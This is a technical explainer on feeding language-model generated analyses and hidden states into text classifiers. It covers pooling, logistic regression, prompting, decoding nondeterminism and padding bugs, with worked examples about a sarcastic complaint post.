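# Language-model reasoning as input to text classifiers, and its limits as evidence

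## Text classifiers, language models and generated analyses

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Email services use it to catch spam, and companies use it to route customer messages. Since about 2023, researchers have tried a variant in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first writes a short analysis of the text. A smaller program then picks the category using that analysis. The analysis is in ordinary English and reads like an explanation, but better sorting would not establish whether it is one or what it can be evidence of.

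### Sorting texts with labels

A text classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns one of a set of labels. A software company might use one to label every post about its product, such as the invented example "Great, the update deleted my photos again", as either complaint or praise. To build it, the company first pays people to label a few thousand posts by hand. Most of these form the training set, from which a learning algorithm works out which properties of a post go with which label. The rest form the test set, which the company keeps out of training and uses only to count how often the finished classifier agrees with the human labels. A score on the training posts would mean little, because a program could get it by memorising them.

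The classifier works on numbers, so each post has to become a feature vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on the field, illustrate this with a classifier for film reviews that has six features:

- the count of words on a list of positive words
- the count of words on a list of negative words
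- whether "no" occurs (1 or 0)
- the count of first- and second-person pronouns
- whether an exclamation mark occurs (1 or 0)
- the natural logarithm of the length, counting words and punctuation

Their method, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight learned from the training set, adds the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum *z* into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + *b*  and  P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

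The example weights in the textbook are 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, with *b* = 0.1. In the photo post, "great" counts as one positive word and "my" as one pronoun. The length is eight with the comma, and ln 8 is about 2.08. The other features are zero, assuming that "deleted" is not on the negative list. So *z* = 2.5 + 0.5 + 1.46 + 0.1 = 4.56, and the probability that the post is positive is 0.99. The weights only illustrate the arithmetic, and they concern films, but the error is a natural one for any method that counts words, because the only openly emotional word in the post is a happy one.

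Modern classifiers usually take their features from an embedding model rather than from hand-made counts. An embedding model is a neural network that turns texts into vectors, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. This older approach still compares well with asking a language model for the label. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models on 37 tasks, eight of them classification. On the classification tasks, the best embedding model averaged 90.8 per cent accuracy, and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2. Running all 37 tasks once cost 14 cents with that embedding model and $154 with Gemini. The comparison favours the embedding models in one respect, because they were used with a labelled training set, and each new text took its label from the most similar texts in that set, while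 the language models had only an instruction. Still, a company that already has labelled posts has good reason to keep a small trained classifier somewhere in its system, and must then decide what input to give it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt (the text the user supplied) and on what the model has already written.

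Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from the vectors at other positions, with more weight on the relevant ones. The vector at one token position in one layer is called a hidden state. In models that generate text, attention at each position can use only that token and earlier ones. The hidden state at "Great" is therefore the same whether the post goes on to report deleted photos or rescued ones. The hidden states can reflect the bad news only from "deleted" onwards. At the last position, the model converts the top layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

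A model trained only to continue text is of little use for analysing it. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model which, when told to translate "The small dog" into French, responded that the small dog crossed the road. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on a large collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. A user can then ask the model for a label. A label can also be taken from the model's next-token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin put a sentence into a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Prompting does not change the model's weights. A model is called frozen when its weights stay unchanged while someone trains a classifier on its outputs or hidden states.

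Users can also ask for reasoning before the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the original form of the technique, the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps, and the model then writes similar steps. Developers now train models to do this by default, largely by rewarding them on problems whose answers a program can check. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) formalize the difference for classification in *TextReasoningBench*. Here *x* is the text, *y* is the label and *z* is the written reasoning (not the sum above). Without reasoning, the model picks the most probable *y* given *x*. With reasoning, it first generates *z* token by token from *x*, and then generates *y* from both *x* and *z*. Since the input still includes *x*, the model can draw on the text as well as the reasoning, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that *z* affects *y*.

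### Three ways to use an analysis

Suppose someone asks a language model to analyse the photo post and decide whether it is a complaint or praise. It might return this:

> "Great" is sarcastic, because nobody is pleased to lose photos. "Again" shows that an update has deleted the author's photos before. The author is fed up, and the post is a complaint.

This passage is a generated analysis, which is free-text reasoning that a language model writes about an input text on request. Its verdict is the label it states or plainly implies. Here the last sentence states the verdict, though the first two already strongly imply it.

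The simplest way to use a generated analysis is to keep the verdict and discard the reasoning. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, gives a typical example, in which a few words of reasoning about the phrase "one of those people" are followed by the word "Verdict" and the label for hate speech. A short script can extract the label, but it will do so even when the label contradicts the reasoning. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, includes one such output, in which a Llama model generated an explanation that a post demeaned gay people and fell under the definition of hate speech, and then labelled the post "Normal".

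Giving the text of the analysis to a second model avoids part of this difficulty. The second model receives the reasons along with the verdict and can learn from labelled examples how much to trust either. Gatto, Sharif and Preum (2023) tried this for that reason on political tweets in *Chain-of-Thought Embeddings for Stance Detection on Social Media*. More recently, in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on tweets, covering the people and events involved and any implied meaning. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, to keep a verdict out of the notes. An embedding model turned the tweet and the notes into separate lists of 768 numbers, and a small neural network classified the two lists joined end to end. Brook and Markov measured macro F1, the average across classes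 of a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. It was 0.75 with the notes, 0.72 with the tweet alone and 0.70 when Gemini chose the label itself. The gain is modest and comes from one collection of tweets, but it suggests that a model's notes can be useful without a stated verdict, and can be more useful than the model's own verdict.

It is also possible to skip the words and take the numbers behind them. When the language model processes the last token of its analysis, it computes a hidden state there that can draw on the post and on the whole analysis. Someone who uses that hidden state as the feature vector for the whole sequence is doing final-token pooling. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states over a span of tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write the two for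 a generated text of *T* tokens with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*_T:

final-token pooling: *h*_T  
mean pooling: (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T) / *T*

Either one gives a vector of fixed length, however long the analysis is. In the photo example, the last token is the full stop after "complaint". The method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means using an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights for anyone to run. A company that uses a closed model through a web service usually gets only the text.

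A generated analysis is useful mainly because it can supply information that the post leaves out. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) defines sarcasm as an utterance that is positive on the surface and conveys a negative or critical intent, and the photo post fits this definition. The post doesn't mention annoyance, but the analysis contains words such as "sarcastic" and "fed up", which even a classifier built on word counts could use. In other cases, the post leaves out background knowledge. A reader has to know which group "one of those people" refers to before recognizing the phrase as an insult, and a language model may have learned this in training. Kim et al. (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, add a practical motive, which is that the language model can do the interpreting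 while the final decision stays with a traditional classifier that takes little compute to run and is easier to inspect.

If the model receives only the post and an instruction, it has no other information about the author. Its analysis can spell out what the words usually imply, but it cannot add evidence beyond the words themselves about whether this particular person was joking.

### Three claims about an analysis

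People who find such an analysis convincing may be convinced of different things. One is the predictive claim that generated analyses help a classifier predict labels. A single analysis, however good, cannot establish this claim, because it concerns a whole collection of posts. To test it, the company would have to train one classifier with the analyses and another without them, and compare the two on the same test set.

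The process claim is that the analysis shows how the language model reached its answer. For the photo post, this would mean that the model chose "complaint" because "Great" clashes with the lost photos and because of the word "again". *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model emits before its answer from the English text they spell, and observes that the English "reads like a description of reasoning work". A text can read that way without being accurate. Jurafsky and Martin caution that a language model that assigns a label on request may be unable to explain its choice. Faithfulness is the technical term for how accurately an explanation reports what determined the answer.

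The factual claim is that the analysis is true of the text or its author. According to the analysis above, the author is being sarcastic, has lost photos to an update before, and is fed up. The author could confirm or deny all of this, and the company's records might show whether the photos were lost.

None of these claims implies another. The author might be a volunteer tester who wanted the update to empty the photo folder and is sincerely glad that it worked a second time. The factual claim would then fail, because the analysis would be wrong about the sarcasm and the mood. The process claim would also fail if the word "deleted" alone settled the model's answer, and it would have answered "complaint" whatever sentences came first. The predictive claim could still hold, because most people who post about deleted photos are unhappy, and over several thousand posts the wording of the analyses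 may track the human labels closely enough to raise the classifier's score.

Suppose the tester is still cheerful, but the model's answer did depend on the clash between "Great" and the loss of photos, as described in the analysis. The analysis is then correct about the model but wrong about the author. If the company's old classifier already handled sarcastic posts because it had seen plenty in training, adding the analyses would leave its test score unchanged, so the analysis would also be of no use for the sorting.

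The factual claim can also be the only one that is true. Suppose the author did lose photos in March, lost more in June and is sick of it, but the model again based its answer on the word "deleted" and the analysis again did not improve the old classifier's results. A support worker who phoned the author could confirm every detail but would not learn why the model answered "complaint".

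## How a generated analysis becomes a feature vector

To test the predictive claim, the software company has to build a classifier that takes the analyses as input, so it must turn each analysis into a feature vector. A common method combines a frozen language model, final-token pooling and logistic regression. This leaves many details unspecified, and several of them can change the results without producing an error message.

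### The procedure

In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the procedure is:

1. Write a prompt with a gap for the text, and keep its wording fixed.
2. Put a text *x* into the gap and let the frozen model generate an analysis *z*. Save the tokens.
3. Join the prompt and *z* into one sequence of *T* tokens, and run it through the frozen model once.
4. Keep the hidden state at token *T* in one chosen layer *l*. This is the feature vector *h*.
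5. Do the same for every labelled text. For each number in *h*, compute the mean and standard deviation over the training set. Then standardise *h* by subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations.
6. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the standardised vectors and their labels:

   *p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid is the function that turned the film-review sum into a probability

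7. For a new text, repeat steps 2 to 4 and reuse the saved means, standard deviations, *w* and *b*.

The dot in *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results. Steps 2 to 4 don't use the labels, and the prompt must not contain them, because a new post has no label. *Rotate2Think* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) also generates the text first and then runs the whole sequence through the model, but it averages the states over the reasoning instead of keeping the last one.

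### What the last token can draw on

Step 4 keeps the state at one token and throws away the rest. That is reasonable only because attention in these models runs in one direction. At each position *t*, the model computes a relevance score *s*(*t*, *u*) for each position *u* and converts the scores into weights:

weight(*t*, *u*) = e^*s*(*t*,*u*) / [e^*s*(*t*,1) + … + e^*s*(*t*,*t*)]  if *u* ≤ *t*  
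weight(*t*, *u*) = 0  if *u* > *t*

Programs get the zeros by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the conversion, because e^(−∞) is zero. The forum thread *Does the transformers Trainer.train() automatically set positional attention masks?* includes this standard description.

Suppose the instruction and the photo post take up 100 tokens and the analysis another 50, so *T* is 150. The state at position 150 can draw on the whole post and the whole analysis. Information from "Great" can reach it directly or through the word "sarcastic" in the analysis, whose state already includes information from the post. The state at "deleted", inside the post, cannot draw on the analysis. The state at the first token of the analysis can draw on the post but not on "fed up", which comes later.

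The state at position 100, the end of the prompt, is therefore the same with or without an analysis after it, apart from rounding. The company can get both vectors from one pass over all 150 tokens, then train a classifier on each to see whether the analysis helped.

### From three numbers to 4,096

Suppose that a hidden state had only three numbers, and that after standardising they were *h* = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) for the photo post. Suppose also that training had produced *w* = (1.5, −0.4, 0.6) and *b* = −0.2. Then:

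score = 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.20 + 0.20 + 0.72 − 0.20 = 1.92  
*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.92)) ≈ 0.87

If *p* is the probability of a complaint, the classifier labels a post a complaint whenever the score is above zero, as it is here. If the third number had been −2.4, the score would have been −0.24 and the label would have been praise. Nobody chose what the numbers in a hidden state mean, as someone did for the features of the film-review classifier.

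Real states are much longer. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8.2 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state. If the company has 1,000 labelled posts, the regression must find 4,097 values (the weights and *b*) from 1,000 examples. Unless some of the vectors are exact combinations of others, some set of weights will classify all 1,000 posts correctly whatever the labels are, even if they are random. A classifier that fits accidents of its training posts is overfitting, and it will do worse on new posts than on the ones it was trained on.

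Logistic regression makes this worse if nothing restrains it. Once some set of weights separates the training posts, doubling every weight (and *b*) makes every prediction more confident and improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. With *y*ᵢ = 1 for a complaint and 0 for praise, the learning algorithm minimises

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + (1/2γ) ‖*w*‖²

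where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a smaller γ means a stronger penalty. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses this formula with γ = 1, for a classifier that works out from a last-token state which of two numbers is larger. The penalty is also the reason for dividing by the standard deviation in step 5. A number that varies little from post to post needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty makes large weights expensive. Subtracting the mean matters less, because *b* can absorb the difference.

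In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) calculate how many of 4,096 numbers would each separate two classes perfectly by chance when there are very few examples. With *n* examples per class, the expected count is 4,096 × 2(*n*!)² / (2*n*)!, which is about 33 when *n* is five and falls below one only when *n* reaches eight. Yet their classifiers often worked with a few dozen examples, which Buckmann and Hill attribute to strong correlations between the numbers in a state. Ten principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original numbers, accounted for 58 to 79 per cent of the variation, depending on the dataset.

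Some researchers therefore reduce the vector to a few principal components before fitting the regression. The order of rescaling and reduction matters. When Buckmann and Hill rescaled the components to equal variance, accuracy fell off sooner as they added more of them, because minor components then counted as much as major ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which applies a similar recipe to token probabilities, standardises first, then keeps up to 15 components and fits the regression. Buckmann and Hill got their best results with the weakest penalty they tried, which is not what the coin-toss argument would lead one to expect. Because the best strength varies, the company would have to try several on a validation set, which is labelled data that it keeps for such choices and doesn't use for training or the final test.

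### Generating the analysis

If the company prompts the model for a verdict, the analysis of the photo post ends with "the post is a complaint", and the last token comes straight after the model's own label. A classifier trained on the state at that token may do little more than recover the label and correct the model's regular mistakes. That may be all the company needs, but to find out whether the reasons add anything, it should leave the request for a verdict out of the prompt, as Brook and Markov did, and check that the model doesn't give one anyway.

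The wording of the prompt matters too, even when the model generates no text. Mantha used frozen models to match medical exam questions to the correct answer, usually from four options. Wrapping each text in a prompt that called for a one-word answer or summary raised one model's validation accuracy (Granite-4.2-3B) from 37.5 to 50.1 per cent, with the layer and learning rate unchanged.

The company must also choose how the model picks its tokens. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same post gets a different analysis, and a different feature vector, every time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes most but not all of this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which "eggs" and "butter" are almost equally probable as the next word. A tiny rounding difference decides between them, and everything after that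 word can then differ. Rounding can change when a server processes a request together with other users' requests, because the hardware then splits up its sums differently.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of texts processed together). The outputs varied, though much less when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats. Recomputing the model's last step in 32 bits whenever the leading tokens had close scores raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

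For its labelled posts, the company can avoid the problem by generating each analysis once and saving it. It can't do that for future posts, so it should analyze its test posts with the same hardware and settings it will use for those. If it samples several analyses of each post, it must keep them together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier would be tested on posts it was trained on.

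A length limit can also cut off an analysis before it is finished. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), uses hidden states to predict whether a generated program works. Klassert stopped generation at 4,000 tokens, and on one set of problems, between about 10 and 50 per cent of the responses contained no usable program, depending on the model. Some were refusals or had formatting errors, but two of the four models often used up the limit on reasoning. If an analysis is cut off in this way, token *T* is wherever the limit fell, perhaps in the middle of "the author is fed up", and its state is hard to compare with one from a finished analysis. Klassert excluded the responses without a usable program from the experiments, but the company has to sort every post, so it needs a fallback for unfinished analyses, such as its old classifier.

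### Deciding which token is last

In the photo example, the last token seemed to be the full stop after "complaint", but a chat model's sequence may not end there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that such a model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which a rule called a chat template inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking and often where a message ends. Depending on the settings, the sequence may end with the full stop, a marker that closes the message, or a marker that opens a new reply. Templates differ even between models made from the same base model. Running the formatted text through the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) can also add some markers a second time.

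All of these positions can draw on the complete analysis, but their states differ. A full stop and an exclamation mark start from different token vectors, while a closing marker starts from the same vector in every analysis. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, append an end-of-sequence token wherever one is missing and read the state there, so every text ends with the same token. Klassert extracted states at four places, including the first and last tokens of the program. Wang and colleagues got better text embeddings by averaging over all the generated tokens instead of using only the final one.

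Padding makes the last token harder to find. To process texts of different lengths together, software adds padding tokens to the left or right of the shorter ones. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Transformers*, a widely used library for running language models, describes a built-in classifier that finds the last token that isn't padding. If no padding token has been specified, the classifier uses the last position in the row, even if it holds padding.

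Older code for BioGPT, one of the library's models, found the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, since positions are numbered from zero. For a text of five tokens padded to eight on the right, this gives position 4, which is correct. With the padding on the left, the real tokens occupy positions 3 to 7, so position 4 holds the second token. SemanticDiff's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* records the correction and notes that the old code returned wrong results silently. Qwen3's padding token is also a control token, and another change recorded on SemanticDiff fixed code that had mistaken one for the other. It is safer to find the last token with the attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions hold real tokens, as Mantha did. Klassert avoided padding by processing one text at a time, which is slower.

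### Layers and saved states

The Transformers library can return the states from every layer, in a list that starts with the initial token vectors. A model with 36 layers therefore gives 37 entries, and it is easy to pick a layer one away from the intended one. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which studied a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, trained a separate logistic regression for each layer and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Picking the layer by its test score would exaggerate the result, because the highest of 36 scores is partly due to luck. The choice of layer can affect accuracy considerably. In one of Mantha's comparisons, using the states from halfway up Granite gave 37.0 per cent accuracy and using those from the top layer gave 47.1 per cent, though Mantha also cites research on 32 other tasks in which middle layers often beat the last.

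Step 3 runs the analysis through the model again because generation stops as soon as the model has picked the last token, *T*, before it has computed a state there. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes outputs that include one set of scores for each generated token, and the model computes each set from the state at the previous token. Someone who saves states during generation and takes the last one therefore gets the state at *T* − 1, not the state at *T* that a second pass would give. If token *T* is a closing marker, the state at *T* − 1 is the state at the full stop, which may be what they wanted.

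Using different software for the second pass can change the results. Klassert generated text with vLLM, a program built for speed, and recomputed the states with Transformers. The two programs gave small but significant differences in token probabilities. Since version 0.18, vLLM has been able to extract states itself. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a version that saves them only for the prompt, so the user has to send the analysis back as part of a new prompt. States from the two programs may not be interchangeable. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, its last-layer states have not gone through the model's final normalisation, a rescaling step, so a classifier trained on normalised states would receive numbers on a different scale. Saving the token numbers along with the text also helps, because splitting the text into tokens again doesn't always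 give the same tokens.

Keeping only one state per post saves a lot of disk space. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B states for a sequence of about 8,000 tokens take 268 megabytes. A single state in the same format takes about 8 kilobytes, so the vectors for 1,000 posts would take about 8 megabytes.

### Reading the prompt without an analysis

The same classifier can work without an analysis. The company would put the post into a prompt, run it through the frozen model once and read the state at the last token. Steps 5 and 6 stay the same. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this approach on 444 programming tasks to predict, before a model had written any of its first attempt, whether that attempt would be correct. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the study also tested a version that removed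 whatever a straight-line relation to prompt length could explain from each of the state's 2,560 numbers. Generated analyses need a similar check. If a model writes more about complaints than about praise, a classifier could score well just by picking up the length of the analysis.

Researchers can also read a model's internal state partway through its reasoning. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) predicted whether a model would solve a problem from its state at the end of the prompt, and again after 10, 20 and up to 90 per cent of the reasoning.

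A classifier trained on average states over prompts is unlikely to work on average states over reasoning. Sharma and colleagues compared the two. Within each group, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 to the group's mean, where 1 means identical directions, but the similarity between the two group means was only about 0.66. The company would need to train a new set of weights if it switched from prompts to analyses.

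### The Bank of England study

Buckmann and Hill tested direct reading thoroughly, on 17 tasks that included detecting spam and irony and classifying the sentiment of financial news. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, compressed to run on an ordinary computer without a GPU. They gave the model a sentence and a question about it, such as whether a tweet was ironic, in a prompt that ended with "Answer:", and did not have it write an analysis.

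They trained two kinds of classifier, one on the model's outputs and one on its states. The outputs are logits, the scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities, and this classifier received only those for the candidate answers, such as "Yes" and "No". The other classifier received all 4,096 numbers of the final-layer state at the end of the prompt. The two are closely related, because each logit is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in that state:

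logit("Yes") = *h*·*v*_Yes  and  logit("No") = *h*·*v*_No

where *v*_Yes and *v*_No are fixed lists of weights inside the model. Asking the model for its answer amounts to checking which logit is larger. A regression on the logits can correct a habit of saying "Yes" too often, but it has only two numbers to work with. A regression on the state can make the same correction and can also use information that doesn't affect either logit. In the experiments, it did better than the regression on the logits.

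With 100 labelled examples, the classifier trained on states averaged 80 per cent accuracy over the 17 tasks. Llama's own answers averaged 62 per cent, and those of GPT-4, a leading model at the time of the experiments in late 2023, averaged 77. These averages somewhat overstate the classifier's advantage, because GPT-4 had no labelled examples to learn from and was still ahead on 11 of the 17 tasks, usually by three points or less. The classifier's overall lead came from the other six, especially spotting clickbait (97 per cent against 72) and judging attitudes to atheism (77 against 47). With more training data, the classifier beat GPT-4 on all but four tasks.

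The instructions in the prompt affected accuracy much more than the size of the model did. In the two datasets where Buckmann and Hill varied the wording, prompts with few or no instructions lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points when training examples were scarce. Among prompts with complete instructions, accuracy varied by about five points. A Llama model with 13 billion parameters and another model with 3 billion both averaged 79 per cent.

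The paper also indicates roughly how many posts a fair test needs. If a classifier gets 75 per cent of 100 labelled examples right, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 18 points wide, and with 250 examples it is 11 points wide. A difference of three points, like the one between the averages, would be too small to detect in a single test of that size.

Buckmann and Hill also tested which words the classifier relied on by deleting one word at a time from 30 financial sentences and measuring how much the score changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.31 with one author's ratings of the words. The correlation rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole phrases, which left the sentences more grammatical. This explanation comes from changing the input, so it doesn't depend on anything a language model writes about itself.

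### Fine-tuning and computing costs

All the classifiers described so far leave the language model unchanged. The alternative is to attach a classification head, a small set of trainable weights that turns a hidden state into a score for each label, and train the model along with it. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) notes that this also requires an open-weight model.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained such heads on the final token of patent texts, again without a generated analysis. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. These matrices still change the hidden states, so training can adapt the last token's state to the task, whereas a logistic regression on a frozen model uses that state as it is. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 score of 0.860 on a private collection with five classes, with 12.2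 million trained parameters. PatentBERT, an older and smaller model made for patents, scored 0.854. Four repeat runs with the Llama model failed to converge.

A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the number of tokens gives a fair estimate of the compute required. This table uses the 100-token prompt and 50-token analysis from above, and its first two rows use a model with 4,096 numbers per state.

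| Method | Tokens processed for each new post | Values fitted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, state at the end of the prompt | 100 | 4,097 |
| Frozen model, state at the end of the analysis | 300 (150 to generate, 150 in the second pass) | 4,097 |
| Classification head with LoRA, no analysis | 100 | 5.6 to 42 million in the main comparison by Yousefiramandi and Cooney |

The difference in waiting time is larger than it appears from the table, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate an analysis one token at a time. The ratio also grows with the length of the analysis. At Klassert's limit of 4,000 tokens, the total would be 8,200, or 82 times the number of tokens in the prompt.

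Training, by contrast, takes less computation with a frozen model than with fine-tuning. The company processes each labelled post once and saves the vector. It can then try many penalties, and any layers whose states it saved, without running the model again. Mantha trained small neural networks on saved vectors in this way and reports that a run takes minutes. Fine-tuning needs repeated forward and backward passes through the whole model for every setting. In *InnerThoughts*, Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the last prompt token's states from all layers at once. They report results that sometimes came close to fine-tuning with a fraction of the computation.

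Large models are slower than older classifiers, even when used in ways that need less compute. On the same GPU, the Llama model with its classification head processed 1.9 patents a second, while PatentBERT processed 35.5.

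## What the final token's hidden state contains

The company's procedure keeps only the final token's hidden state from each analysis, which is normal practice. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes final-token pooling as the most common way to get a vector from a generative model, because only the last position can draw on the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the last token's state can serve as a summary because the token "has seen" everything. One-way attention does allow information from the whole text to reach the last position, but the state is a summary only if it retains the right information.

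### Access and summary

In the photo example, the prompt and the analysis total 150 tokens. At 4,096 numbers per token, one layer holds 614,400 numbers for the whole sequence, and final-token pooling keeps only the last token's 4,096. Much of the information in the text has to be lost, and a longer analysis has to fit into the same 4,096 numbers.

A token's distance from the end of the text also matters. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a limit on how much a change to one input token can alter the final vector. With final-token pooling, the limit depends on a single number, the influence of that token on the last one, which can shrink quickly over many layers. In the paper's similarity tests on long texts, last-token vectors got sharply worse as the texts grew, and mean pooling was more stable. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites two other studies in which the state at an end-of-sequence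 token depended heavily on the tokens just before it. In a generated analysis, those tokens are usually the verdict, so the remark about "Great" at the start of the photo analysis may have less influence on the final vector.

### The next-token objection

A more basic objection concerns what the state is for. The model converts the top-layer state *h* into next-token probabilities, using the same weighted sums as in the Bank of England study:

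P(next token is *t*) = e^(*h*·*v*_t) / Σ_u e^(*h*·*v*_u)

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the token that came next, so it favours keeping information about the rest of the text only as far as it improves that prediction.

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. One, about a merger, ends with a chief executive saying that the deal was done. The other, about a hospital patient, ends with a surgeon saying that the procedure was done. Just before the last word, the plausible continuations are the same in both: "done", "complete", "successful". The two hidden states at that point may therefore be close together, although the sentences have almost nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the distance between them. The illustration also applies to analyses. Whether an analysis ends in "the post is a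 complaint" or "the post is praise", the most likely next token after the full stop is probably a marker that closes the message.

The objection applies most directly to the top layer, because no later position uses that layer's output. In lower layers, later positions attend to the states of earlier ones, so training also favours information there that helps predict later words.

Two states can also be very similar and still be easy for a classifier to tell apart. Suppose all complaints had the state (10, 9, 0.3) and all praise had (10, 9, −0.3). Their cosine similarity would be 0.999, and a search engine that ranked texts by similarity would treat them as near duplicates. A logistic regression would separate the classes perfectly using only the third number. Many studies that criticise last-token states compare the vectors directly, with no trained weights, so their results may understate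 how well a classifier would perform on those states.

Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, found some evidence that useful information about a text can be present in its vector but outweighed. They passed text vectors through the model's own output layer to see which tokens scored highest. For a sentence about a video game released in November 2003, the top tokens from ordinary language models were mostly words such as "and" and "the", with a few related to the text. Versions of the same models adapted for embedding gave words such as "game" and "November". The adaptation had mainly changed one principal component, and they could bring out the key words by adjusting that component by hand. Some of their eight embedding models used averaged states, so the finding isn't specific to the last token.

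If the state serves to predict the next token, one remedy is to write a prompt whose next token is the wanted information. PromptEOL puts the text into a sentence that ends with "means in one word:" and reads the state at the end. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 29.9 to 47.1 per cent on a six-emotion task and from 68.7 to 76.4 per cent on sorting bank customers' queries, but its score on one test of detecting duplicate questions fell from 47.0 to 26.1. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that with one-word prompts, final-token pooling did better than two kinds of averaging on both of its benchmarks. Buckmann and Hill's prompts used the same principle by ending in "Answer:".

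The company could do this too, by adding a line such as "In one word, the author is:" after each analysis. This would probably help with the sorting, but it would also shift the hidden state towards a verdict, a drawback if the company wants to know whether the reasons contribute anything.

### Averaging over the generated text

Wang and colleagues compared the last token with the average on text that a model had generated. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia image captions, they asked Qwen3-14B to imagine what the scene would look like, without giving it the image. The model generated 128 tokens per caption, and they took the top-layer states at those tokens.

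To judge the vectors, they used kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities. One table contains the similarity between every pair of caption vectors, *K*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ. The other contains the similarity between every pair of corresponding images, *L*ᵢⱼ = *v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ, with vectors from a separate image model. The score is close to an ordinary correlation between the tables:

alignment = Σ *K*′ᵢⱼ*L*′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*′ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*′ᵢⱼ²)

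The primes mean that row and column averages have been subtracted first. If two power stations look alike and neither looks like a parrot, a high score requires the power stations' captions to have similar vectors and the parrot's caption to have a different one.

Averaging over all 128 tokens gave an alignment of 0.411. The best single position gave 0.291, max pooling (which takes the largest value in each dimension across the tokens) gave 0.351, and an average weighted by the model's attention gave 0.293. The score rose as the average included more tokens. Wang and colleagues also split each text into thirds and found that mixtures of the three parts scored higher than any one part, which suggests that different parts of a text contribute different information. They saw the same pattern with maths problems, science questions and protein descriptions, where the reference vectors came from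 correct solutions or protein structures.

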